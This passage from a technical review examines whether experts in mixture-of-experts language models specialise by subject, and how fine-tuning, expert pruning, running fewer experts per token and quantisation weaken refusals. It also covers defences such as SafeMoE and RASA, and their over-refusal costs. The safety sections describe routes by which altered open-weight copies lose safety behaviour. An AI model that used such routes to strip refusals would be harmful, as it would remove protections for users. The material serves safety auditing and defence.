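Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, used the routing weights themselves. They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains, including chemistry, physics and the humanities. For each layer, they looked for experts that mattered in nearly every domain:

1. Record the weight that the router gives every expert at the last token of each question.
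2. Average the weights within each domain and rank the experts.
3. Keep the experts that rank in the top k in more than 80 per cent of the domains, where k is the number that run for each token.
4. Drop any expert that another one beats on both average rank and consistency across domains.

They call the remaining experts the Standing Committee. In the layers they highlight, the committee has two to five members, which together receive 30 to 70.5 per cent of the routing weight. The highest figure comes from four of the 64 routed experts in a late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In some other layers, the committee is a single expert that receives about 14 per cent of the weight.

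Using the last token probably explains part of this result. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words whatever the subject, and a router that receives nearly the same vector each time will select nearly the same experts. Aleksandrov and colleagues counted every token in their comment-labelling test and found much less concentration in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages. They again found small committees, which received 12 to 66 per cent of the weight. In the 14 layers for which they list both results, only 8 of the 28 committee members for web text also belonged to the committee for MMLU. Membership therefore depends heavily on the text, which weakens the claim that the same committee serves every domain.

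One experiment tested whether the committee matters by switching off its experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time, and giving the model MMLU questions.

| Committee switched off | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Layer 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| Layer 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Layer 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The share of wrong answers hardly changed, so the main effect was that the model stopped giving a usable answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this result with the effect of switching off other experts that run equally often. The test therefore shows that the model needs these experts to answer, but not that they have a special role in reasoning.

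Their evidence for such a role is a list of tokens. Words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to the same committee members in several domains, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many experts. This fits Jiang and colleagues' conclusion about syntax. However, "Suppose" can appear in any domain and chemical symbols mostly cannot, so the list would look much the same if experts responded only to particular words.

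### Why similar tokens go to the same experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain routing through geometry. Because the score for expert i is a dot product with its router vector r_i, the scores for two tokens with vectors u and v can differ by at most

$$|r_i \cdot u - r_i \cdot v| \le \lVert r_i \rVert \, \lVert u - v \rVert.$$

If two tokens' vectors are close together, their router scores must be too, so the tokens will usually go to the same experts, except when experts' scores are nearly tied. The paper derives a tighter limit on how much the scores can differ by considering mainly the directions in which the tokens' vectors vary most. Texts on different subjects tend to produce different internal vectors, so they tend to use different experts, even though nothing in the router refers to subjects.

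Dissimilar vectors can also get similar scores. For example, if every router vector in a layer has zero as its second number, the tokens (2, 0) and (2, 5) get identical scores even though they are far apart. In measurements on five models, similar vectors always had similar scores, while dissimilar vectors only sometimes did. The paper's abstract calls similar internal states "necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but the measurements support only "sufficient".

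A token's vector also depends on its context, especially in later layers. In gpt-oss-20b, "apple" went to many of the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about everyday life or computer code, but the overlap was smaller in later layers.

Three of their experiments show how this can mislead an examiner:

- **Style can matter as much as content.** They compared the experts used for solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60 per cent of their most-used experts. One model's solutions to two different problems shared about as many.
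- **A prompt does not predict the answer's routing.** In the model Ling-mini, pairs of prompts used almost identical experts. Once the model began to answer, some pairs continued to do so and others diverged sharply.
- **Unrelated prompts can use the same experts.** In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an article about Wimbledon used nearly identical experts. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10 per cent, but it raised the loss on answers substantially.

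An examiner who logs only prompts might therefore conclude that 20 of those 32 experts are unimportant, even though the model needs some of them to write its answers. The last result may be specific to reasoning models, since the researchers found no comparable effect in the instruction-tuned ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. They suspect that gpt-oss always begins its answers the same way, so its final layers prepare the same output whatever the prompt.

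The geometric account explains how the router divides up the tokens, but not whether the experts then learn different things. Another study suggests that they do. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, point out that each token an expert processes changes both the expert's router vector and its input matrices along the direction of that token's vector. Over many tokens, the router vector and the expert come to respond to similar inputs.

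Ahrac and colleagues tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 1,000 Wikipedia titles and found that experts with higher router scores also tended to have stronger internal activity. They then removed the part of each token's vector that lay along the router vector, without changing which experts ran. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss between 1.6 and 54 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction. The router vector therefore carries information that the expert uses.

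Load balancing can weaken this link. The older balancing loss changes every router vector after every token, including those of experts that did not run. Ahrac and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether they used this loss or the bias method. In the layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias method. Experts may therefore be easier to tell apart in models that use the bias method, such as DeepSeek's, but one pair of small models is not enough to establish this.

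### RouterInterp and unrelated specialities

Lasy and colleagues developed RouterInterp, a method for finding out why a router chooses an expert. They contrast the hypothesis of domain specialisation, in which each expert covers one coherent field, such as medicine, with that of superposed specialisation, in which each expert covers several narrow, largely unrelated topics.

They give two arguments for superposed specialisation. The first, described earlier, is that unrelated topics can share an expert because they rarely occur together.

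The other argument is that load balancing can make the router spread tokens on the same subject over many experts. A small training batch may contain text on only a few subjects, but the balancing loss still requires the router to use all the experts. This argument is weaker for OLMoE, whose batches contain about four million tokens and so probably cover many subjects. It would still apply if the developers calculated the balance over small parts of each batch.

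To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues took SAE features from the residual stream just before each layer:

1. For each token and expert, calculate the margin, which is the gap between the expert's score and the score it needs to be chosen.
2. Estimate how much each active feature adds to that margin.
3. For each expert, pick the 20 features that support it most strongly when it runs compared with when it does not. No feature may belong to more than one expert.
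4. Have a language model describe each feature, then sort the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.
5. Count how many clusters each expert's 20 features fall into.

Domain specialisation predicts one cluster. If features were assigned at random to 50 clusters of equal size, the expected number would be

$$50 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6.$$

The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, so an expert's features have something in common, but far less than they would if the expert had a single speciality.

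The result is good evidence against a very strict form of domain specialisation. But with 50 clusters, even a purely medical expert's features might fall into several, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery. The chance figure of 16.6 also assumes that the clusters are equal in size. If some are much larger, random features would fall into fewer clusters, and the measured averages could be closer to chance than they look. Shuffling the features between experts and recounting would give a better comparison.

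One randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b shows what a mixed expert looks like. Its features include:

- words for bruises, blisters and other injuries;
- code and scientific notation;
- the endings of company and brand names;
- electronic components, such as diodes and resistors.

An examiner who tested this expert only on medical text could easily label it a medical expert.

RouterInterp then turns an expert's 45 strongest features into a single written explanation. To score it, a second language model reads the explanation and predicts whether the expert runs on the highlighted tokens in each of 100 extracts. The expert actually runs on them in 15 of the extracts.

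| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Herbst and colleagues' expert labels | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always predicting that the expert runs | 0.26 | 0.26 |

These are F1 scores. RouterInterp is clearly better than the alternatives, but its explanations are unreliable. With one of the two SAEs tested on gpt-oss-20b, only 47 per cent of the positive predictions were right, and they covered 64 per cent of the real cases. The labels that scored above 0.8 in Herbst and colleagues' test score much lower here, partly because half of the extracts in that test were real cases, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach.

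### Splitting a feature between experts

Zhuo and colleagues study what experts produce instead of why the router picks them. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the output of an MoE layer before it is added to the residual stream, which lets them calculate exactly how much each expert contributed to a feature.

The SAE calculates the strength f of an active feature by taking the dot product of the layer's output y with a learned vector w and adding a fixed number b:

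$$f = w \cdot y + b.$$

Since y is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs, this becomes

$$f = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i\,\bigl(w \cdot E_i(u)\bigr) + b.$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one expert. The split is exact, because the dot product of a vector with a sum equals the sum of its dot products with each term.

In the earlier example with four experts, expert 1 had a weight of 0.73 and output (0.5, −1.0), while expert 2 had a weight of 0.27 and output (2.0, 0.4). For a feature with w = (1, 0) and b = −0.1, expert 1 contributes 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.365 and expert 2 contributes 0.27 × 2.0 = 0.54. The feature's strength is 0.365 + 0.54 − 0.1, or about 0.8. Expert 2 supplies about 60 per cent of the two experts' contribution, although its router weight is only 0.27.

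Zhuo and colleagues applied this to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features per layer. They ignored negative contributions, converted the positive ones into shares and averaged these over 1.5 billion tokens. They counted an expert as dominating a feature if its average share of that feature was at least 20 per cent.

| Experts that dominate a feature | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
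|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| One | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Two | 32.5% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| Three or more | 3.1% | 1.3% | 3.6% |

More than half of the features in each layer have a single dominant expert. The router's weights alone do not explain this. In layer 30, the highest routing weight for a token averages 23 per cent, while the largest contribution from one expert to a feature averages 51 per cent.

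However, 20 per cent is a low share for an expert to be called "dominant", because the other experts could together supply the remaining 80. The size of the SAE probably also affects the result. In an SAE with a million features, many respond only to a narrow kind of text, and the geometric account implies that similar tokens will go to the same experts, so a narrow feature will tend to have the same main contributor each time. An SAE with fewer, broader features might find less concentration, but the study used only one size.

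Zhuo and colleagues labeled the experts in layer 30 by having GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 of the features that each expert dominates. For four of the experts, the table gives the share of descriptions that matched the expert's main theme, and the share that matched the same theme in a random sample from the other 127 experts.

| Expert | Theme | Its own features | Other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
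| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These differences are very strong, but the researchers picked the four experts as examples. GPT-5.5 also gave all 128 experts a short label and sorted the labels into eleven groups. The computing group has 28 experts, and the mathematics and reasoning group has 20. Another 36 are in groups that are not subjects, such as punctuation and document layout. A count over labelled subjects could not have revealed these groups.

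Some labels combine unrelated topics, such as "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness" and "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". More experts may be mixed in this way than the labels show, because the instructions limited each label to nine words and allowed GPT-5.5 to omit the less common topics.

The SAE does not explain 25.1 per cent of the variation in layer 30's output, so an expert may do things that none of these features describe. Zhuo and colleagues did not test whether the labels predict an expert's behaviour on new text, or what happens when an expert is removed. They propose that removing an expert should mainly affect the features it dominates, but leave testing this to later work.

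### Ranking the neurons inside experts

Zhou and colleagues look inside the experts. Their finding that two samples on one subject share far more of their important neurons than samples on different subjects rests on a measure of importance called RAMP:

$$I = \lVert d \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t (g_t\, a_t)^2},$$

where a_t is the neuron's activity on token t and g_t is the routing weight of its expert, which is zero if the expert does not run. The vector d is what the neuron adds to the expert's output for each unit of activity. A neuron therefore scores highly if it is often strongly active in an expert with a high routing weight and has a large effect on the output.

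The two samples from a subject overlap more than they would if the router were only sending similar texts to the same experts. Zhou and colleagues checked this by choosing neurons at random while keeping the number of important neurons in each expert the same. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher on average, so the two samples also agree on which neurons matter within each expert.

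The neurons for a subject are unevenly spread over the experts. A tenth of the experts held between 53 and 84 per cent of the top 1 per cent of neurons for a subject. For a typical subject, 13 to 23 per cent of the experts had clearly more than their share of the neurons that were important for that subject alone, and together these experts held 66 to 83 per cent of those neurons.

In all six models, those experts also received a larger share of the tokens from their own subject than from other subjects, by 4 to 26 percentage points. An expert can therefore favour medicine and still hold neurons for chat, code and mathematics. This explains how some studies can find that routing depends on the subject while others find no clear boundaries between experts.

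Zhou and colleagues then used the ranking to prune the least important neurons from the models' routed experts. They added up each neuron's importance across eleven domains and kept either three quarters or half of the neurons in each layer. The table shows how much of the original model's average performance remained.

| Model | 75% of neurons kept | 50% of neurons kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93% | 61% |
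| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97% | 83% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 98% | 84% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 91% | 66% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 94% | 88% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 95% | 83% |

The ranking clearly identifies neurons that the models can do without, but pruning neurons does not always work better than pruning whole experts. On GLM-4.7-Flash, with a quarter removed, a second version of the method, which balances the domains, averaged 71.9 over 11 tasks. REAP, which removes whole experts, averaged 69.0, and the version in the table averaged 67.9. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with half removed, REAP scored 60.8 and the better of the two neuron methods scored 52.7.

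The most informative result for an examiner came when Zhou and colleagues changed the text they used to rank the neurons. When they ranked the neurons using all eleven domains and removed half of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved only 0.6 per cent of the HumanEval coding problems. When they used only the five domains with written answers, the pruned model solved 63.4 per cent. Both versions kept the same number of neurons, so the model's ability to write code depended on which ones remained. The importance scores therefore reflect something about what neurons do, and not only how active they are.

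### Where the studies disagree

The clearest disagreement is between RouterInterp and the SAE split. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts cover collections of unrelated topics, while Zhuo and colleagues find experts with a recognisable speciality.

Part of the difference comes from what they measure. RouterInterp uses features that enter a layer and affect the choice of expert, while Zhuo and colleagues use features that the experts help to produce. The router might choose an expert for many unrelated reasons even if most of that expert's distinctive output concerns Java. The way they summarise their results also adds to the difference. RouterInterp prohibits experts from sharing features and aims to list every distinct pattern, while the nine-word labels emphasise the main theme. They also studied different models.

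These differences do not fully resolve the conflict, because the two papers give opposite advice on whether one short label can describe an expert. Applying both methods to the same layer of the same model would help settle the question. The mixed labels in Zhuo and colleagues' own list suggest that the answer will vary by expert.

The Standing Committee and SAE split findings conflict less than they appear to, although both studies include Qwen3-30B-A3B. The committee finding concerns how much routing weight an expert receives at the end of a question, whereas the SAE split counts each feature once, however rarely it is active. An expert could therefore receive a large share of the weight but dominate few features, or seldom run but dominate thousands. In layer 30, every expert dominates at least 224 features, and the ten with the most account for only 20 per cent of the links between experts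 and features.

Findings conflict on whether the committee is the same in every domain. Zhou and colleagues found that both Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE route tokens differently depending on the subject, and Wang, Xu and colleagues' own results for web text show that most of the members change. The evidence favours the weaker claim that a few experts receive much of the weight on any one kind of text.

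### Whether an auditor can say "this expert handles chemistry"

Each method answers a different question.

| Question | Suitable method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which experts run on chemistry text? | Token counts, for answers as well as prompts | What the experts do with the tokens |
| Do a few experts receive most of the weight? | Average routing weights over all tokens | Whether the model needs them |
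| Why does the router choose this expert? | RouterInterp | Many cases that its explanation gets wrong |
| Which concepts does this expert add? | SAE on the layer's output | Anything that the SAE does not capture |
| Which neurons matter most for chemistry? | RAMP ranking | Whether other neurons could replace them |
| Does the model need this expert for chemistry? | Ablation, with other experts as controls | How the expert contributes |

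No published result supports the claim that a particular expert "handles chemistry". The closest candidate is expert 6 in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which GPT-5.5 labelled "chemistry terminology and notation". But expert 84 in the same layer has the label "food chemistry and nutrition", and expert 95 has "chemical and algebraic notation". Zhuo and colleagues also labelled the experts in only that layer, out of the model's 48.

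Load balancing makes it unlikely that an expert handles only one subject, such as chemistry. Suppose chemistry makes up 1 per cent of the text. With an even load, each Qwen3-30B-A3B expert processes 6.25 per cent of all tokens. Even if one expert ran for every chemistry token, only 16 per cent of the tokens it processed would be about chemistry. An auditor who removed it as a "chemistry expert" could damage unrelated abilities.

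To support a stronger claim about expert 6, an auditor could:

1. Log its use on chemistry questions, on the model's answers and on text of similar style about other subjects.
2. Split the layer's features between the experts, and check the label on text that played no part in writing it.
3. Switch off expert 6 and measure the change in both chemistry and other scores.
4. Repeat the ablation with experts 84 and 95, with all three together, and with several unrelated experts that run equally often.

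If chemistry scores fell much further than the others, and only when expert 6 was off, the auditor could say that the model relies on that expert for chemistry. If they fell only when all three experts were off, the auditor could make that claim only about the group. If they hardly fell, the knowledge could be in other layers, or other experts could be making up for the loss, as Engmann and colleagues' causal audit suggests they often can.

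Without such a test, the auditor can say only that many of the features expert 6 helps to produce in layer 30 concern chemistry. That is a reason to examine the expert first when looking for dangerous chemical knowledge, though other parts of the model could still contain it.

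## Re-testing safety after the weights are changed

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it and publish the new version. People often do this for ordinary reasons, such as teaching the model a new task or fitting it onto a smaller machine. vLLM's documentation describes a ready-made tool that deletes experts, with worked examples. An examiner who has tested only the developer's release therefore can't assume that the findings hold for the copies people use.

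| Change | What it alters | Effect on routing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, router frozen | Attention, experts or both | Shifts because the router's inputs change |
| Fine-tuning, router trained | The router as well | Shifts for both reasons |
| Removing experts | Deletes experts and their router vectors | Sends their tokens to other experts |
| Running fewer experts per token | One setting, no weights | Drops the lowest-scoring of the chosen experts |
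| Quantisation | Rounds the parameters | Can swap nearly tied experts |

### Fine-tuning with the router frozen or trained

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Freezing part of a model leaves its parameters unchanged while the rest trains. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that researchers have no agreed practice on freezing in MoE models.

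Fine-tuning can change which experts run even if the router is frozen, because it can change the token vectors that the router receives. Suppose that expert 2's router vector is (1, 0) and expert 3's is (0, 1). A token vector of (1.0, 0.1) gives them scores of 1.0 and 0.1, as in the earlier four-expert example, so expert 2 runs. If fine-tuning the attention changes that token's vector to (0.5, 0.7), the scores become 0.5 and 0.7, and expert 3 runs instead.

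Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured this shift at the last token of harmful requests. Their measure, safety routing drift, is the KL divergence between the router's probabilities before and after fine-tuning:

$$d = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where p_i is the probability that the original model's router gives expert i, and q_i is the fine-tuned model's. In the example, if experts 1 and 4 keep their scores of 2.0 and −1.0, the drift is 0.046.

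In three small models, the drift grew during training, and the models answered more harmful requests as it grew. This happened even with harmless training data, although data that included harmful examples had a much larger effect. Most of these experiments trained only small additions to the attention part, so the router's parameters never changed. When Kim and colleagues compared this method with training all of OLMoE's parameters on the same data, freezing the router gave no protection. The model gave unsafe answers to 62 per cent of harmful requests when they trained only the attention additions, and to 58 per cent when they trained everything.

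Their remedy, SafeMoE, keeps the routing of harmful requests close to the original:

1. Before fine-tuning, record the router's probabilities for 100 harmful requests.
2. Fine-tune as usual for one pass through the data.
3. Take some extra training steps that reduce the drift from the recorded probabilities, averaged over the layers.
4. Repeat until the fine-tuning ends.

SafeMoE added about 2 per cent to the training time and reduced performance on the new task by at most about one point. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

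| Model | Original | After ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

The first two models learned to summarise dialogues from data with some harmful examples mixed in. The other four were trained only on harmful examples, which is a harsher test.

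SafeMoE reduced both routing drift and unsafe answers, which is stronger evidence that drift causes unsafe answers than the correlation between them, but it does not isolate routing as the cause. When only the attention weights can change, the extra steps can restore the routing only by moving the tokens' vectors back towards their original values, and that alone might restore refusals. SafeMoE also helps only if the person fine-tuning the model chooses to use it.

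### Safety training that mostly reroutes

A related problem can arise when someone fine-tunes a model to make it safer. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained all of OLMoE's parameters so that the model would refuse three kinds of jailbreak. It then gave harmless answers to 99 or 100 per cent of the jailbreak prompts. But when the researchers had it process the same prompts with the experts that the original model would have chosen, the figure fell to between 54 and 61 per cent. Much of the improvement had come from sending the prompts to other experts, and the original experts had been only partly fixed.

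Their method, RASA, trains the experts and the router in turn:

1. Pair harmful requests that the model refuses with reworded versions that it answers.
2. Find the experts that run more often for the reworded versions.
3. Freeze the router and train only those experts, about 10 to 15 per cent of the total, to refuse.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat the reworded versions more like the refused ones.
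5. Repeat with new batches, choosing the experts again each time.

After this training, OLMoE gave harmless answers to 94 to 96 per cent of the jailbreaks even with the original routing. Qwen3-30B-A3B's share of harmless answers rose from between 4 and 9 per cent to 100 per cent when it was trained on all three kinds together.

RASA also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, Qwen3-30B-A3B's over-refusals rose from 5 to 24 per cent and OLMoE's from 17 to 24 per cent. Training all the parameters led to over-refusal rates of 50 to 97 per cent. RASA was also less effective in long conversations where an attacker adapts to each reply. With an extended version of RASA, models gave harmless answers in only about half of those tests.

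Liang and colleagues found that SafeMoE hardly helped against these jailbreaks. This is unsurprising, because SafeMoE preserves the original model's behaviour, and the original models already answered most of these prompts.

### Removing experts to save memory

Expert pruning deletes whole experts, usually without further training. REAP, from Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, gives each expert the score

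$$S_i = \frac{1}{|X_i|} \sum_{u \in X_i} g_i(u)\, \lVert E_i(u) \rVert,$$

where X_i is the set of tokens in a sample text that use expert i. In the four-expert example, expert 1 has a weight of 0.73 and an output of length 1.12, so it scores 0.82 for that token. Expert 2 has a longer output, 2.04, but a weight of only 0.27, so it scores 0.55. REAP averages these values over the tokens that use the expert and deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer. An expert that runs rarely but contributes a lot when it does can therefore survive.

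| Model and test | Original | 25% of experts removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, coding | 55.8 | 55.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, creative writing | 81.1 | 80.4 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, multiple choice | 72.1 | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| Kimi K2, coding | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Kimi K2, multiple choice | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |
| Kimi K2, tool use over several turns | 35.5 | 26.3 | 16.4 |

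Removing half of the experts in Kimi K2 barely affects its coding performance but cuts its score for tool use over several turns by more than half. When Lasby and colleagues chose which experts to remove using a sample of general web text instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, and some pruned models scored zero. By the same reasoning, if the sample contains no harmful requests, the pruning method REAP may remove experts that matter mainly for refusing them.

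In an independent test, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026, *Prune, Don't Merge*) found larger losses. They used REAP to remove experts from two 30-billion-parameter models, which they tested on five tasks from a web-hosting company. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 93.6 per cent of its quality on writing tasks with a quarter of its experts removed, but only 70.3 per cent with half removed. For Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the figures were 95.9 and 42.8 per cent. Most of the significant losses on email templates came from unusable output, such as invalid formatting or answers that ran on without stopping, which a safety test must not count as refusals.

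Pruning also changes which experts run. If someone deletes expert 2 in the four-expert example, expert 3 takes its place with a weight of 0.13. In a layer that runs eight of 128 experts, deleting a random quarter would leave only about 9 per cent of tokens with all eight of their original experts, and deleting a random half would leave 0.3 per cent. REAP does less damage than this suggests because it removes the experts that contribute least. But *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) points out that retraining only the router cannot generally restore what a missing expert did, unless a remaining expert does something similar. If refusals depended on a deleted expert, retraining the router might not bring them back.

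Little direct evidence exists on safety after expert pruning. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. The effects of removing or merging experts depended heavily on how much safety data was included, and one merging method was the least stable. Some heavily pruned models appeared more stable on certain fairness benchmarks, but their answers to the same prompts differed more from the original model's. Weight sparsity, a finer kind of pruning that sets individual parameters to zero, could also change the results substantially.

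### Running fewer experts per token

An operator can also speed up a model by lowering k, the number of experts that run for each token. This does not change the weight files, so a checksum would not reveal it.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, tested nine MoE models with 472 harmful requests. In the main test of seven models, they kept about two thirds of the chosen experts and added wording that discourages refusals. The share of harmful answers rose significantly in three models:

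| Model | Experts kept | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 43.6% | 50.2% |

MMLU scores fell by less than two points, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the change. Human annotators found a somewhat smaller rise of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, and a rise of only 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which could be due to chance. Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B-A3B, became safer, and the remaining two showed no significant change.

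Router design explains part of the difference. Some models take the softmax over all the experts and do not rescale the weights of those chosen, so running fewer experts also reduces the layer's total expert output. All five models of this type gave more harmful answers at some setting with fewer experts. Of the four that rescale the weights, only Qwen3-30B-A3B did, and only when it ran two experts per token instead of the usual eight and its accuracy had collapsed.

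Most of the change arises while the model reads the prompt and writes its first few tokens. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues therefore run every chosen expert for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. With this method, the rate of harmful answers in the three affected models stayed within 1.3 points of the original, and text generation kept at least 85 per cent of the speed gain at small batch sizes.

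### Quantisation

Quantisation seems to harm refusals less than removing experts does. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree on whether quantisation makes models more or less safe, with results depending on the model and method.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) gives figures for two dense models on harmful requests in English. AWQ, FP8 and SmoothQuant are ways to quantise a model.

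| Model | Version | Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Original | 92.9% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-7B | AWQ | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-7B | FP8 | 92.4% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-7B | SmoothQuant | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 83.3% | 16.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ | 80.6% | 17.5% | 1.6% |

AWQ and FP8 changed the scores by less than one standard deviation of the original models' scores, which is 1.5 points for Gemma and 3.3 for Llama. The SmoothQuant version gave almost no valid answers, which is the only reason it gave no unsafe ones.

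For MoE models, *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* found quantisation more stable than removing or merging experts, though not harmless. In the *SafeStart* tests, a four-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, but its harmful answers fell by 8.5 points. A drop in quality is therefore not a reliable sign of a drop in safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from six models, the largest in the 7-billion-parameter class.

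*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that quantised models kept the direction in their internal vectors that is linked to refusal, while in pruned models it shifted and safety fell. This may explain why quantisation might do less harm, but it is only indirect evidence about removing whole experts.

According to *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, up to 21 per cent of answers switched between biased and unbiased after quantization, while the overall score stayed the same. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Tests should therefore include borderline requests, where the original model's refusals may be weakest.

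### Whether refusals depend on routing, a few experts or the whole model

Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of safety mainly to routing, while Liang and colleagues place more emphasis on particular experts. When Liang's group reset only the selected experts in the repaired OLMoE to their earlier parameters, the share of harmless answers fell from 100 to 31 per cent. Resetting the same number of random experts lowered it to 92 per cent. Red-team studies have also found that refusals can depend on a small share of a model's experts.

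Marbut, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that refusal is spread unevenly across the model and that its signals differ from the routing signals.

The studies also differ on which layers matter. In the 16-layer OLMoE, Kim and colleagues found the most drift in the upper layers, and protecting only the upper half of the layers worked about as well as protecting all of them. Liang and colleagues' method picked 86 to 96 per cent of its experts from the first four layers. But the average difference between refused and answered prompts was about the same in every layer. The early layers' experts were more likely to be picked because those layers varied more from batch to batch, so the concentration is partly a result of the selection method.

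The evidence best supports the view that safety behaviour is spread unevenly across experts. Some experts matter far more than others, but copying only the repaired experts into the original OLMoE raised the share of harmless answers from 10 to 74 per cent, still short of 100. An examiner can use a list of safety-related experts to decide where to look first, but checking that those experts are intact cannot replace testing the model's answers.

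### What is known only for small models

| Finding | Largest MoE model tested | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned models keep much of their capability | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion |
| Fine-tuning weakens refusals, and SafeMoE limits this | Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion |
| Running fewer experts can weaken refusals | Qwen2-57B-A14B | 57 billion |
| Safety training can work by rerouting | Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion |
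| Removing or merging experts changes safety behaviour | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion |
| Routing drift rises with harmful answers | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 billion |
| Restoring a few experts' old parameters undoes a safety repair | OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 billion |

Kimi K3 has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest model in these safety tests. Its experts are smaller and more numerous, which might spread refusal behavior across more of the model or leave it dependent on a tiny share. The existing results can't show which, so an altered copy of K3 needs its own test.

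### A before-and-after test

The examiner gives the original model and the altered copy the same prompts, with the same software and settings, and compares the answers one by one. Running the original twice shows how many answers change when nobody has altered the weights.

| What to compare | Prompts | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Harmful requests in several wordings | Weaker safety training |
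| Over-refusals | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | A copy that seems safer because it refuses too much |
| Unusable answers | Both sets | Damage that looks like safety |
| Routing | Last token of each harmful request, in every layer | Harmful requests reaching different experts |
| Ordinary answers | Everyday requests in several languages | Harm that refusal tests miss |

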